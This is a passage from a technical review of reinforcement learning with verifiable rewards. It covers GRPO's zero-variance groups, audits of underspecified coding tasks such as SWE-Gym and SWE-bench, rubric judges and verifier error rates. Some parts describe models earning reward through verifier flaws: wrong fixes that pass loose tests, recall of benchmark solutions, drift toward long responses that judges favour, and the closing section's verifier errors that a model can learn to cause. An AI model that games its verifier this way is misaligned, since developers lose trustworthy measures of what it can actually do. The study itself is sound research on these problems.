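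This comes closer to a causal test than the correlation does, because the researchers chose the pools and otherwise matched the settings. The scores needed a correction for validation tasks that crashed, which moved each pool's result by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points, so the three-point gap between the halves is less certain than the failure of the unscreened pool. The unscreened pool probably failed because it had too few useful tasks. During screening, the model never solved 72.7% of the unscreened tasks and always solved 13.4%. At those rates, only about 132 of the pool's 951 tasks would have had mixed results. The experiment shows that replacing useful tasks with unsuitable ones does harm, but not what would happen if a developer added all-fail tasks to a full set of useful ones.

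*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set that includes some tasks the model had always failed. Before training, the model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each programming task four times. The researchers dropped the tasks it solved every time and kept about 5,000 with mixed results. They then added 1,000 tasks it had failed all four times, to keep the set from being too easy. After training, the model solved 56.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, up from 41.8%. The paper's training comparison tests other settings, so the contribution of the 1,000 tasks is unknown.

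There is good reason to treat tasks the model always fails differently from tasks it always solves, because the former may become useful once the model improves, while the model has little left to learn from the latter. However, four failed attempts don't show whether a task is hard or broken. Mixed results don't guarantee that a task is good either, since pass-rate filters can keep mislabelled tasks.

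### Giving zero-variance groups an advantage

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of eight failures only because it compares each failure with the others. Any baseline above zero would give every failure a negative advantage. Several methods set such a baseline in different ways.

For groups that still contain no pass after the extra attempts, AERO replaces the group's average reward with a baseline of (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of passes among n attempts. This estimates the pass rate by assuming that, before any attempt, all pass rates are equally likely. After eight failures the baseline is 0.1, so each failure's reward of 0 is 0.1 below it. The same formula gives 0.9 after eight passes, so each pass's reward of 1 is 0.1 above it.

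*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* proposes adding virtual rewards to the group, without sampling more responses. For example, adding one virtual reward of 1 to eight real zeros would raise the mean to 1/9 and give every real failure a GRPO advantage of about −0.35. The method, AVSPO, monitors how often advantages vanish and uses that to guide the additions. It reduced advantage collapse by 58% to 63% relative to GRPO and raised accuracy by four to six percentage points on models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The reduction in collapse follows almost directly from the design, because the virtual rewards exist to make advantages non-zero, so the accuracy gain is the relevant evidence that the models learned more.

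Le and colleagues vary the advantage from token to token in their method, RL-ZVP. It uses the entropy of the model's distribution over possible next tokens, which is high where the model is unsure how to continue and low where one token is nearly certain. If H is the entropy at a token and H_max is the highest entropy in the same response, the advantages are

α H in an all-pass group, and −α (H_max − H) in an all-fail group,

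where α is a constant, set to 0.1 in the main experiments. In a response with a maximum entropy of 2, a token with an entropy of 0.1 receives +0.01 if all attempts pass and −0.19 if all fail. The token with the maximum entropy receives +0.2 or 0. The researchers wanted to reinforce the points at which the model chooses a line of reasoning, and to avoid discouraging it from exploring there after a failure.

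With the same number of attempts as GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on the six benchmarks from 31.1% to 33.9% for the smaller model and from 49.9% to 55.1% for the larger one. It also did better on average than dynamic sampling and GRESO when those methods used several times as many attempts.

The tests of its parts, carried out with the smaller model on three benchmarks, show that the gain depends on the token weights:

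| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.90% |
| All-pass groups only | 47.75% |
| All-fail groups only | 47.25% |
| Plain +1 and −1, without entropy | 46.88% |
| GRPO | 46.79% |

Simply rewarding every pass and penalising every failure was hardly better than ignoring the groups in which every attempt scored the same. The results also depended on the constant α. The advantage over GRPO disappeared at 0.05, and the result was about a point worse than GRPO at 0.3. Le and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for these three benchmarks rather than the final one, which makes small differences hard to interpret. AMC23 alone accounts for about 70% of the gain in this table.

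### Heavier weights for tasks with few successes

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) changes the weight of the whole task. One of its schemes, Linear-R, calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's pass rate from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the pass rate. With one pass in eight attempts, the pass gets +7 and each failure −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 in GRPO. A failure's advantage stays at −1 as the pass rate falls, and the scheme also assigns −1 to every attempt in an all-fail group.

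One argument for heavier weights comes from calculating how fast the pass rate rises under different weighting schemes with the same total weight. If time is measured in updates, GRPO's weighting is the fastest. If an update at pass rate p instead takes time proportional to 1/p, because successes are harder to find when p is low, the best weighting puts much more emphasis on low pass rates.

Their experiments partly support this. A 3-billion-parameter base model rose from 2.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles to about 80% with heavier weights and about 74% with GRPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gain for another base model was slight. The choice of weights made no meaningful difference for two models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and started at roughly 30% to 40% accuracy.

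The all-fail groups had a less consistent effect. On the puzzles, setting their advantages to zero made training less stable and the result worse, though still better than GRPO's. On GSM8K, the researchers had to set these advantages to zero for the first 50 or 100 steps. The base model solved only 1.3% of the problems, so penalties from all-fail groups would otherwise have dominated the gradient.

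### What a penalty can convey

These mixed results fit the mathematics of the gradient. A penalty makes the sampled failures less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other responses. Suppose the correct response has a probability of 0.001 and the failures in the group have a combined probability of 0.2. If an update halves the failures' probability to 0.1 and the remaining responses share the difference in proportion to their current probabilities, the correct response rises only to about 0.0011. Nearly all of the redistributed probability goes to wrong responses that were not in the group. In a real model, the split depends on how shared parameters link the responses, but the verifier has still provided no information about which of the remaining responses is correct.

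The covariance form of the gradient leads to the same conclusion. If a task's pass rate is exactly zero, every response fails, so equal penalties cancel out over many groups. At a low pass rate, the average penalty points only weakly towards success, because g_fail is much shorter than g_pass.

Linear-R shows that with groups of 16 and a pass rate of 0.01, 85% of the groups are all-fail but supply only about 6% of the average gradient. All-fail groups can still affect the noise of the update, which may be why removing them made training on the puzzles less stable.

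Entropy weights add no information about the task, because the algorithm computes them from the model's own probabilities. On a task the model always solves, the effects of RL-ZVP's rewards average out to roughly zero, since the entropy at a token depends only on the text before it and acts like a baseline. The method can gain more from tasks whose attempts all score the same by chance. On a task with a pass rate of 0.9, all eight attempts in a group pass 43% of the time, and reinforcing those passes moves the model in the right direction. Le and colleagues observed lower entropy and longer responses during training, so part of the improvement may come from a general change in how the model writes. For a task the model never solves, something else has to produce a first success, such as a hint or an easier version of the task.

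### More gradient without better performance

Penalizing a wrong action should be more informative when there are few alternatives. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a conversation between several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to reason before deciding, using groups of eight attempts. When all eight attempts chose the same wrong action, the group gave no signal, although a direct penalty would have favoured the other action, which was correct.

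Training barely changed the model's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the decisions to speak and to stay silent even though speaking is right only about 13% of the time. The score was 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training with a reward for correct decisions, and 0.549 when the reward also encouraged the decision to depend on the reasoning. These differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

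Mendi and Bent tested whether the model had received too little training signal by making the attempts more varied, increasing the usable gradient and training for longer. They estimate that the effective gradient grew by a factor of five to ten, but performance on new conversations levelled off at the same point.

This result is evidence against using the number of mixed groups, or the size of the gradient, to measure how much a model will learn. It doesn't show which examples supplied the extra gradient. If the extra gradient came mainly from conversations on which the attempts already disagreed, the model still received no correction where it was confidently wrong. Mendi and Bent suggest trying a baseline shared across all tasks, or one predicted by a second network, because either could give a negative advantage to a mistake that every attempt makes.

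## What does a task teach when its description omits what the verifier checks?

A task is underspecified if its verifier enforces a requirement that the model cannot find in the description or in anything else it has access to. For example, hidden tests may call the model's function by a name the model was never given, and neither extra attempts nor penalties for failure will reveal that name. Audits of programming tasks have often found this fault, especially among tasks that looked merely hard.

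### Open-ended, underspecified and contradictory tasks

An open-ended task also leaves choices to the model, but its verifier accepts every good choice. A request to speed up a slow program is open-ended if the verifier checks only the program's output and running time. The same request is underspecified if the verifier also checks for a class name that the request doesn't mention.

In a contradictory task, the description specifies one behavior but the verifier checks for another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task whose description specifies that a function takes an argument of type Element, while the test passes it a Document. A model that follows such a description exactly fails, and only attempts that depart from it can earn reward.

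This example comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of its 731 public tasks. About half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or its environment. The main fault in another 141 was an unstated requirement, and only 15 had a contradiction. Adding a sentence can often repair an underspecified task, but fixing a contradiction requires changing the existing text or the test.

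### Silent tasks and misleading tasks

The effect of a hidden requirement on training depends on how likely the model is to meet it without seeing it. Let q be the probability that an attempt satisfies the description, and m the probability that an attempt that does so also meets the hidden requirement. The pass rate is q × m.

Suppose that 80% of the model's attempts are correct (q = 0.8). If the tests require a function name that the model would choose in only one of 10,000 correct attempts, the pass rate is 0.00008, and more than 99.9% of groups of eight contain no pass. This task is silent because it uses computation but almost never changes the model. If the tests instead require one of two equally likely designs, half of the correct attempts match (m = 0.5), the pass rate is 0.4, and 98% of groups contain both passes and failures. This task is misleading because a correct attempt with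 the other design receives the same negative advantage as a wrong one.

The gradient from a misleading task isn't entirely useless, since wrong attempts still fail. The variance of the reward has two parts:

q m(1 − m) + m² q(1 − q).

The first part comes from the guess among correct attempts, and the second from the difference between correct and wrong attempts. If m is 0.5, the guess accounts for 56% of the variance when q is 0.2 and 83% when q is 0.8. As the model improves at the stated task, the reward depends more on the guess.

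### The SWE-Gym audit

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 tasks from public software projects, to measure how often task descriptions omit what the verifier checks. Each task gives the model a code repository and an issue, which is a report of a fault or a request for a change. The hidden tests come from the change the project's developers made to resolve the issue, which also serves as the reference fix.

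Collections like SWE-Gym admit a task if the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them. This shows that a pass is possible, but not that other correct fixes would pass. The researchers therefore examined the tests one assertion at a time. An assertion is a single condition that a test checks, such as the exact text of an error message. The audit covered the assertions in the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing, and had four steps:

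1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged whether an assertion could reject a correct fix. They saw the issue, the test, the reference fix and the relevant code, but not how often a model had solved the task. Details that the repository reveals, such as a naming convention, did not count as missing.
2. If either model flagged an assertion, each wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the flagged detail.
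3. The researchers' system ran the tests on the alternatives. A task counted as faulty only if a flagged assertion rejected an alternative that its author model considered a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the ratings differed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's fix and the two then debated the case. This cleared 171 of these tasks.

Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected correct fixes. In about half of these, the tests required behaviour that the issue did not request. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and some tasks had several of these faults.

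Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but the claim that the alternative is correct rests on the models' judgement. Both models upheld 963 of the verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. Two of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the verdicts. Both found the required information missing for 33 of 45 flagged assertions. For 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher found it missing in three and the other in one. Agreement was weaker on tasks the base model sometimes solved, where both researchers supported 25 of 37 flags, so the audit may overstate the fault in those tasks.

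### Failed tasks and faulty tests

To relate the fault to difficulty, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight attempts per task from the base model, Qwen3.5-9B. They then drew a training set of 512 original tasks, excluding those the model solved every time. The set contained 77 tasks with no passes and 435 with one to seven.

In 57 of the never-solved tasks (74%), a test rejected correct fixes and the researchers could not repair the task by adding to its description. The same was true of 85 of the sometimes-solved tasks (20%). Including the tasks they did repair raises the shares to 83% and 28%. The contrast is similar in the larger pool from which the set came, at 61% against 21%, based on labels that human annotators made for another study.

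A pass rate of zero in eight attempts is weak evidence that a task is hard. The researchers gave the model 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at the tasks in the pool that it had never solved. The tests rejected correct fixes on 79% of the tasks that stayed unsolved and on 34% of those the model now solved at least once.

### Which flawed tasks supply the gradient

Three training runs on the original set produced 3,840 groups of eight attempts, of which 2,365 were mixed. The two sorts of flawed task contributed very differently:

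| Tasks in the original set | Number of tasks | Groups, approximately | Mixed groups | Share of all mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, never solved | 57 | 430 | 21 | 0.9% |
| Flawed, sometimes solved | 85 | 640 | 461 | 19.5% |
| All tasks | 512 | 3,840 | 2,365 | 100% |

The never-solved flawed tasks gave almost no learning signal because attempts at them hardly ever passed, even as the model improved. Their average reward during training was 0.8%. If every task had that pass rate, about 6% of groups of eight attempts would be mixed, meaning they contained both passes and failures, and about 5% were. Among the sometimes-solved tasks, about 72% of groups were mixed for flawed tasks and roughly 70% for the others, so reward variance cannot distinguish a flawed task from a sound one.

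In the pandas-53409 task, from a data analysis library, the issue proposes warning users who pass literal JSON text to a function but doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test accepts only the developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only the wording test.

The researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With two passes in eight attempts, each pass gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If the test had accepted any wording and the four other attempts had passed, each of those four would have received +0.25, so the sentence missing from the description reversed the sign of the update for half the group. Over six groups from this task, eight attempts passed and 15 failed only this test. When the researchers removed the check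 on the wording, 11 of the 15 passed.

A task that attempts rarely pass can also mislead when one does. In moto-5137, from a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services, the issue is a request for a function to return a list of accounts in pages. The tests also require paging for a second list, of organisational units, which the issue never mentions. Of 40 attempts in five groups, 30 failed only the test of the second list. Only one attempt also changed the second function, and it was the only one to pass. Four groups therefore gave no gradient, and the gradient from the fifth reinforced doing more than was requested.

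A mixed group from a flawed task is not always misleading, because its failed attempts may be wrong for other reasons. To estimate how often the flagged assertions caused failures, the researchers disabled them and reran the tests. They could disable every flagged assertion on 20 of the sometimes-solved flawed tasks. In this small sample, 30% of the failed attempts then passed, so flagged assertions had caused them to fail. About half the mixed groups (26 of 49) contained at least one such attempt. The figure of 19.5% is therefore the share of mixed groups that might be misleading, and it falls to 12.2% if only verdicts upheld by both models count.

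Filtering tasks by pass rate mainly removes those that give no learning signal. Dropping the never-solved tasks from the original set would remove 40% of the flawed tasks, but only 4% of the mixed groups (those with both passing and failing attempts) that flawed tasks produce. Dynamic sampling has the same limitation because it keeps every mixed group.

### Adding the missing requirement

If a missing requirement causes the failures, stating it should raise the pass rate. In the task moto-4846, the issue reports that deleting a permission that doesn't exist raises no error, and names the error that Amazon's service raises. The test also requires a particular message with that error, which the issue doesn't give. The base model failed all eight attempts at the original task. After the researchers added one sentence giving the message, it passed seven of eight.

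On average, the number of passes in eight attempts rose by 2.1 on 154 repaired tasks and did not change on 92 unaltered tasks that the researchers remeasured. This is good evidence that the omissions had caused failures, though some repairs also make a task easier. In dvc-4005, for example, the test calls a specific function, so the repair had to name it, which also told the model where to make the change. The model again went from zero passes to seven.

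Many tasks are hard to repair this way. If a test requires a private helper function with a certain name, a complete description would have to specify the developers' implementation. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 passed the checks for leaked solutions and a second audit. Zhang and colleagues combined these with the tasks that had needed no repair and released all 1,087 as SWE-Gym-Verified.

### Training on audited tasks

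The researchers then compared four training sets of 512 tasks each. The original and audited sets had the same numbers of never-solved and sometimes-solved tasks, and the base model's average pass rates on them were close, at 48.3% and 49.8%. The filtered set replaced the 77 never-solved original tasks with sometimes-solved ones, as a pass-rate filter would. The fourth set added stricter tests to the audited tasks. The researchers trained the model on each set three times, with different random seeds, for 80 steps.

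The table gives the average percentage of attempts that solved new tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 | 1.4 points |
| Original tasks, pass-rate filter | 61.3 | 51.4 | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 points |
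| Audited tasks with stricter tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | 4.5 points |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, each of the three runs on audited tasks gained more than any of the three on original tasks. If the sets were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The comparison with the filtered set is less certain, because one run on that set fell 5.7 points below the base model on SWE-Bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's but still less than the audited set's.

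The audit changed the content of the groups by removing tasks that reward guesses and replacing silent tasks with hard ones that the model could learn to solve. Never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the mixed groups in the audited set, against 2.6% in the original set. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. A larger number of mixed groups does not explain the gain. The filtered set had the most, at 70.8% of groups, compared with 65.9% for the audited set and 61.6% for the original. The filtered set also had the highest training reward.

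The comparison also gives little evidence about repair itself, because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a new description. Most of the difference between the sets came from replacing flawed tasks with others. The results cover one 9-billion-parameter model, one agent program and one source of tasks. With only three 80-step runs per set, they don't show whether the advantage would persist in longer training or with a larger model.

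### Wrong fixes that pass

A verifier can also check less than the description requires. In pandas-50796, a fix from the base model passed every test although it ignored the function's `into` argument. To count such false positives, Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different passing fixes to the audited tasks. They counted a fix as wrong only if both AI models rejected it and a script demonstrated the damage. The script had to give the same output with the original code and the reference fix, but a different output with the fix in question.

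By this rule, 26.1% of the passing fixes were wrong. The true share may be higher, because the models could not agree that a further 37.3% were correct, and the rule misses fixes that break nothing but solve only part of the problem. False positives made up between 19% and 36% of passing fixes at every level of difficulty, while the false negatives were concentrated in tasks that the model never solved.

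The researchers turned the scripts into 493 new tests on 143 of the 512 audited tasks. They kept a new test only if it accepted the reference fix and every other passing fix not counted as a false positive. In a sample of passing fixes from training, the new tests caught about a quarter of the false positives. More than half of the false positives were on tasks without new tests.

Training with the new tests lowered the reward on those 143 tasks by about 13 points. Most of this drop came from stricter grading rather than from a change in the model. Applying the same tests to fixes from models trained without them lowered those models' reward by nearly as much. Training with the new tests raised the model's pass rate on them by only 0.4 points in one run and 1.8 in another.

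Scores on new tasks did not change detectably either, with a difference of −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-Bench Pro. This is only weak evidence that false positives do no harm, because the new tests covered about a quarter of the tasks. The benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong fixes, so the benchmarks could miss an improvement.

### Evidence from other training sets

In June 2026, *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, reported a link between unsolved tasks and poor task quality. It separates the clarity of the instruction from its alignment with the tests, because a clear instruction can still omit what the tests enforce. The team built an AI judge that could run commands in the repository and compared its labels with those of human annotators. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true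 cases that it finds. The version that judged alignment best scored about 91% for clarity and 81% for alignment. Alignment is harder to judge because it requires working out which behaviour the tests cover.

Low-quality tasks were much more common among those an internal Qwen model never solved than among those it solved often. Training on tasks filtered for quality improved results on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same. The filter also changed the mix of difficulty, so part of the gain may have come from having fewer unsolved tasks. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by matching difficulty.

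*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 tasks from three other collections. To check the verifier, an AI judge wrote wrong fixes that a competent programmer might submit and correct fixes that differed from the reference, then scored both with the program that computes the training reward. The verifier's tests accepted a wrong fix on 30.0% of the tasks and were too restrictive on 17.6%. They did not check the main problem described in the issue on another 5.0%.

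The judge rewrote the issue for 1,233 tasks, or 6.9%, whose tests and reference fix were sound. In one of these, the issue reported that a program deleted existing files when a hook, a small script that runs during setup, failed. The tests also required the files to survive another kind of failure, so a fix for the reported case alone passed one of three tests. It was reasonable to add the wider requirement to the issue because it concerned behaviour that users see. The judge rejected another task, in which the issue reported that a help message omitted an option. The test required the function to return the message, although a correct fix could print it instead, so a rewritten issue would have had to prescribe the developers' implementation.

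Restrictive tests, tests that checked the wrong thing and rewritten issues together affected about 30% of the tasks, compared with 55% in SWE-Gym. The share varied greatly with the source of the tasks, at about 18%, 25% and 44% for the three collections. The methods also differed. Liu and colleagues gave each task one main verdict, while the SWE-Gym audit looked for any assertion that could reject a correct fix.

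At all five matched checkpoints, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 7,500 curated tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the same model trained on 7,500 uncurated ones. The judge had rejected almost all of the uncurated tasks, so the comparison overstates how much curation would improve an ordinary mixture.

In another comparison, Liu and colleagues took 4,889 tasks whose tests had accepted wrong fixes and changed only the tests, making them stricter. The model trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, higher than any score the model trained with the old tests reached in 350 steps. This disagrees with the SWE-Gym result, but every task here started with tests that the judge had found too loose, whereas only 143 of 512 tasks in the SWE-Gym comparison had new tests. Each model's scores come from a single training run, so the size of the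 gain is uncertain.

### The same fault in benchmarks screened by experts

Human review reduces the number of underspecified tasks but doesn't eliminate them. Three software experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, partly to exclude unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and 500 were selected for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks from the 500 that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

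They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% the tests checked functionality that the description didn't mention. In pylint-4551, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a fix that has no function with that name fails before its behaviour is tested. In sympy-18199, the developers' change resolved three issues and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

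The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks, which were a selected sample of failures, and not to the whole benchmark. Even if all the other tasks were sound, the faulty ones would make up about 16% of the 500. As in SWE-Gym, the fault is common among the tasks that a capable model fails.

A model may also pass an underspecified task because it remembers the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not clearly request. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. Training on public code could therefore reward recall of the developers' solution as well as lucky guesses.

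SWE-Bench Pro was meant to avoid such problems, and its tasks come with human-written requirements. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit in which five engineers reviewed every task flagged by an automated filter. The engineers found 249 of the 731 tasks (34.1%) to be broken, while a review by AI agents with a final human decision found 200 (27.4%). The faults included overly strict tests, omitted requirements, tests that accepted incomplete work, and descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

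When Dan and colleagues repaired this benchmark, they had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix write a solution from each revised description alone. They accepted the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks whether the description contains enough information, although one success doesn't prove that every correct solution would pass. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the resulting 642 tasks. The researchers had already discarded 89 tasks, so the score doesn't show how many earlier failures came from faulty tasks.

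### When the verifier is a rubric

For tasks with no tests to run, such as essays, medical advice or business analysis, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judging model applies to each response. The model in training usually doesn't see the rubric, so the task description can omit criteria just as it can omit what a test checks.

Competent people don't always agree on which criteria a response should meet. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business cases wrote rubrics independently. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and any two differed by 3.6 items on average. On one case, the graders' scores using their different rubrics ranged from 0% to 100%. This was the most extreme example, but it shows that a response can pass or fail because of a choice the task leaves open.

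The wording of a rubric matters too. *RubricBench* (2026) asked two experienced annotators to choose the better of two responses in 100 cases. They chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with model-generated ones, where guessing would give 50%. *Autorubric* (2026) found disagreement on 27.9% of judgements about critical analysis and 14.8% of those about listing items, though the second figure comes from only 27 judgements.

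Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether such differences affect training. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using the same rubrics but five different judging models. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, up from 0.257 before training. The difference between the highest and lowest of these scores was about half the gain from training with the best judge.

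A task graded with a rubric seldom loses all its learning signal, because responses that score the same on one criterion can still differ on others. Individual criteria often give no signal, however. If every response in a group gets the same score on a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. In a training run on medical questions, *RuACT* (2026) found that no response in the group could meet the criterion in 25% of observations, and that every response already met it in 36%.

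Criteria can also interfere with each other when the judge combines their scores into one. Suppose a response asks about a patient's allergies, as one criterion requires, but omits two other points. If its total falls below the group average, GRPO makes the whole response less likely, including the useful question. *CriPO* (2026) calls such criteria suppressed and found them throughout training.

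Rubrics with more criteria reduce the effect of some of the judge's errors. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that if the errors on M equally weighted criteria are independent, the variance of the total error falls in proportion to 1/M. An error that affects all the criteria in the same way, such as a preference for long responses, doesn't average out. In the comparison of judges, training with one judge raised the share of responses that reached a 4,000-character limit from 4% to 97%.

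Disagreement between judges can be a sign that a reward is unreliable. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the average of two judges' ratings, it scored 0.307 on HealthBench, lower than with the better judge alone. They then gave zero advantage to the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges differed most, and the score rose to 0.347. This method cannot detect a requirement that the task description omits if both judges enforce it, because the judges agree on that point.

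## How much verifier error can training tolerate?

On SWE-Gym, stricter tests rejected some of the wrong fixes that had earned reward, but training with the stricter tests brought no detectable gain. In other experiments, training with a verifier that made few errors at first reduced the model's accuracy almost to zero. The harm depends partly on how often the verifier errs, but more on whether the model can learn to cause the errors.

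### Error rates and J

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the probability that it rejects a correct one. The true-positive rate (TPR), the probability that it accepts a correct attempt, is 1 − FNR. The difference between the two acceptance rates is

J = TPR − FPR = 1 − FNR − FPR.

Statisticians call this Youden's index, or J. A verifier without errors has J = 1. A verifier that ignores the response has J = 0, whether it passes 10% or 90% of attempts. If a verifier accepts wrong attempts at a higher rate than correct ones, J is negative.

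Suppose that the chance of acceptance depends only on whether the attempt is correct. Errors of this kind are random, because nothing else about the response makes them more or less likely. With c(y) equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward for response y is

E[r | y] = FPR + J c(y).

A wrong response earns FPR on average, and a correct one earns FPR + J, which is TPR. The constant FPR does not vary with the response, so it drops out of the covariance with g, the direction that makes the response more likely:

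Cov(r, g) = J Cov(c, g).

The unnormalised gradient is therefore J times the gradient from an error-free verifier. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the gradient again but does not change its sign.

### Learning, drift and unlearning

In Rad and colleagues' model of random errors, the outcome depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, the share of correct responses rises towards 1. If J is zero, the updates have no consistent direction, and if J is negative, the share falls towards 0. As long as J is positive, errors change the speed of learning but not its endpoint. They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training without errors.

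The claim about the endpoint assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a penalty, the model settles where the effect of the rewards balances the effect of the penalty. A smaller J weakens the effect of the rewards, so the final accuracy is lower however long training lasts.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, in groups of eight and without the penalty. They checked each program with its tests, then randomly flipped the outcomes at fixed rates. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. The base model solved about 12.8% of these.

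| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction near J = 0 fits the theory. The runs did not confirm the predicted equal endpoints, because accuracy still differed widely between the settings when training stopped. The theory also does not explain the size of the fall at J = −0.1. Accuracy should have changed more slowly there than at J = 0.3, yet it fell by 12.6 points, while the runs at 0.3 gained two or three. Rad and colleagues suggest that some responses grew past the length limit and scored zero even when they would have been correct, which would have lowered J further.

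The two runs at J = 0.3 turned out differently, so J alone does not determine how well training goes. Every rewarded attempt is correct in the run with 70% false negatives, while about 83% of them are wrong at the base model's accuracy in the run with 70% false positives. These runs spent their time at low accuracy, where false positives outnumber genuine passes, and this explains the difference better than the paper's own explanation, which is its law for late training. Under that law, the remaining errors die out faster when there are no false negatives, which would favor the run with false positives.

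### One verifier on easy and hard tasks

A verifier with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20% has J = 0.75. If a task's true pass rate is 20%, then 200 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and the verifier rewards 160 of them. It also rewards 40 of the 800 wrong attempts, so a fifth of the rewarded attempts are wrong. At a true pass rate of 2%, it rewards 16 correct attempts and 49 wrong ones, so about three quarters of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

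The average gradient still points the right way at 2%. A correct attempt is 16 times as likely to earn reward as a wrong one, and random false positives favour no particular mistake, so their effects cancel over many groups. Until they cancel, they add noise. If the directions g all have about the same length, the number of attempts needed for a given signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of

q(1 − q) / (J² s(1 − s)),

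where s is the true pass rate and q = FPR + J s is the share of attempts that earn reward.

| True pass rate | Correct and rewarded, per 1,000 | Wrong and rewarded, per 1,000 | Wrong share of rewarded attempts | Attempts needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 6% | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 20% | 1.8 times |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 75% | 5.5 times |
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 50 | 97% | 44 times |

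Training on hard tasks is slow even with an error-free verifier, and this slowdown adds to that. A positive J therefore guarantees only that updates point in the right direction on average. Error rates that barely matter on a moderately hard task can make a harder one useless within any practical amount of training.

The number of mixed groups, those with both passes and failures, does not reveal this problem. At a true pass rate of 2%, an error-free verifier produces mixed results in 15% of groups of eight. The verifier in the example produces them in 42%, but about 70% of those mixed groups reward only wrong attempts. Even on a task the model never solves, 34% of groups are mixed with this verifier.

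### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Real verifiers rarely err at random. A rule may reject every answer written in an unusual format, and a judging model may accept any response that opens with a confident phrase. Let e(y) be the average amount by which the verifier overpays response y, with a negative value for underpayment. Then

Cov(r, g) = Cov(c, g) + Cov(e, g).

The second term pushes the model towards whatever the verifier rewards too highly. With random errors, it only shrinks the first term, but with systematic errors it can point in a different direction, and it changes as the model changes.

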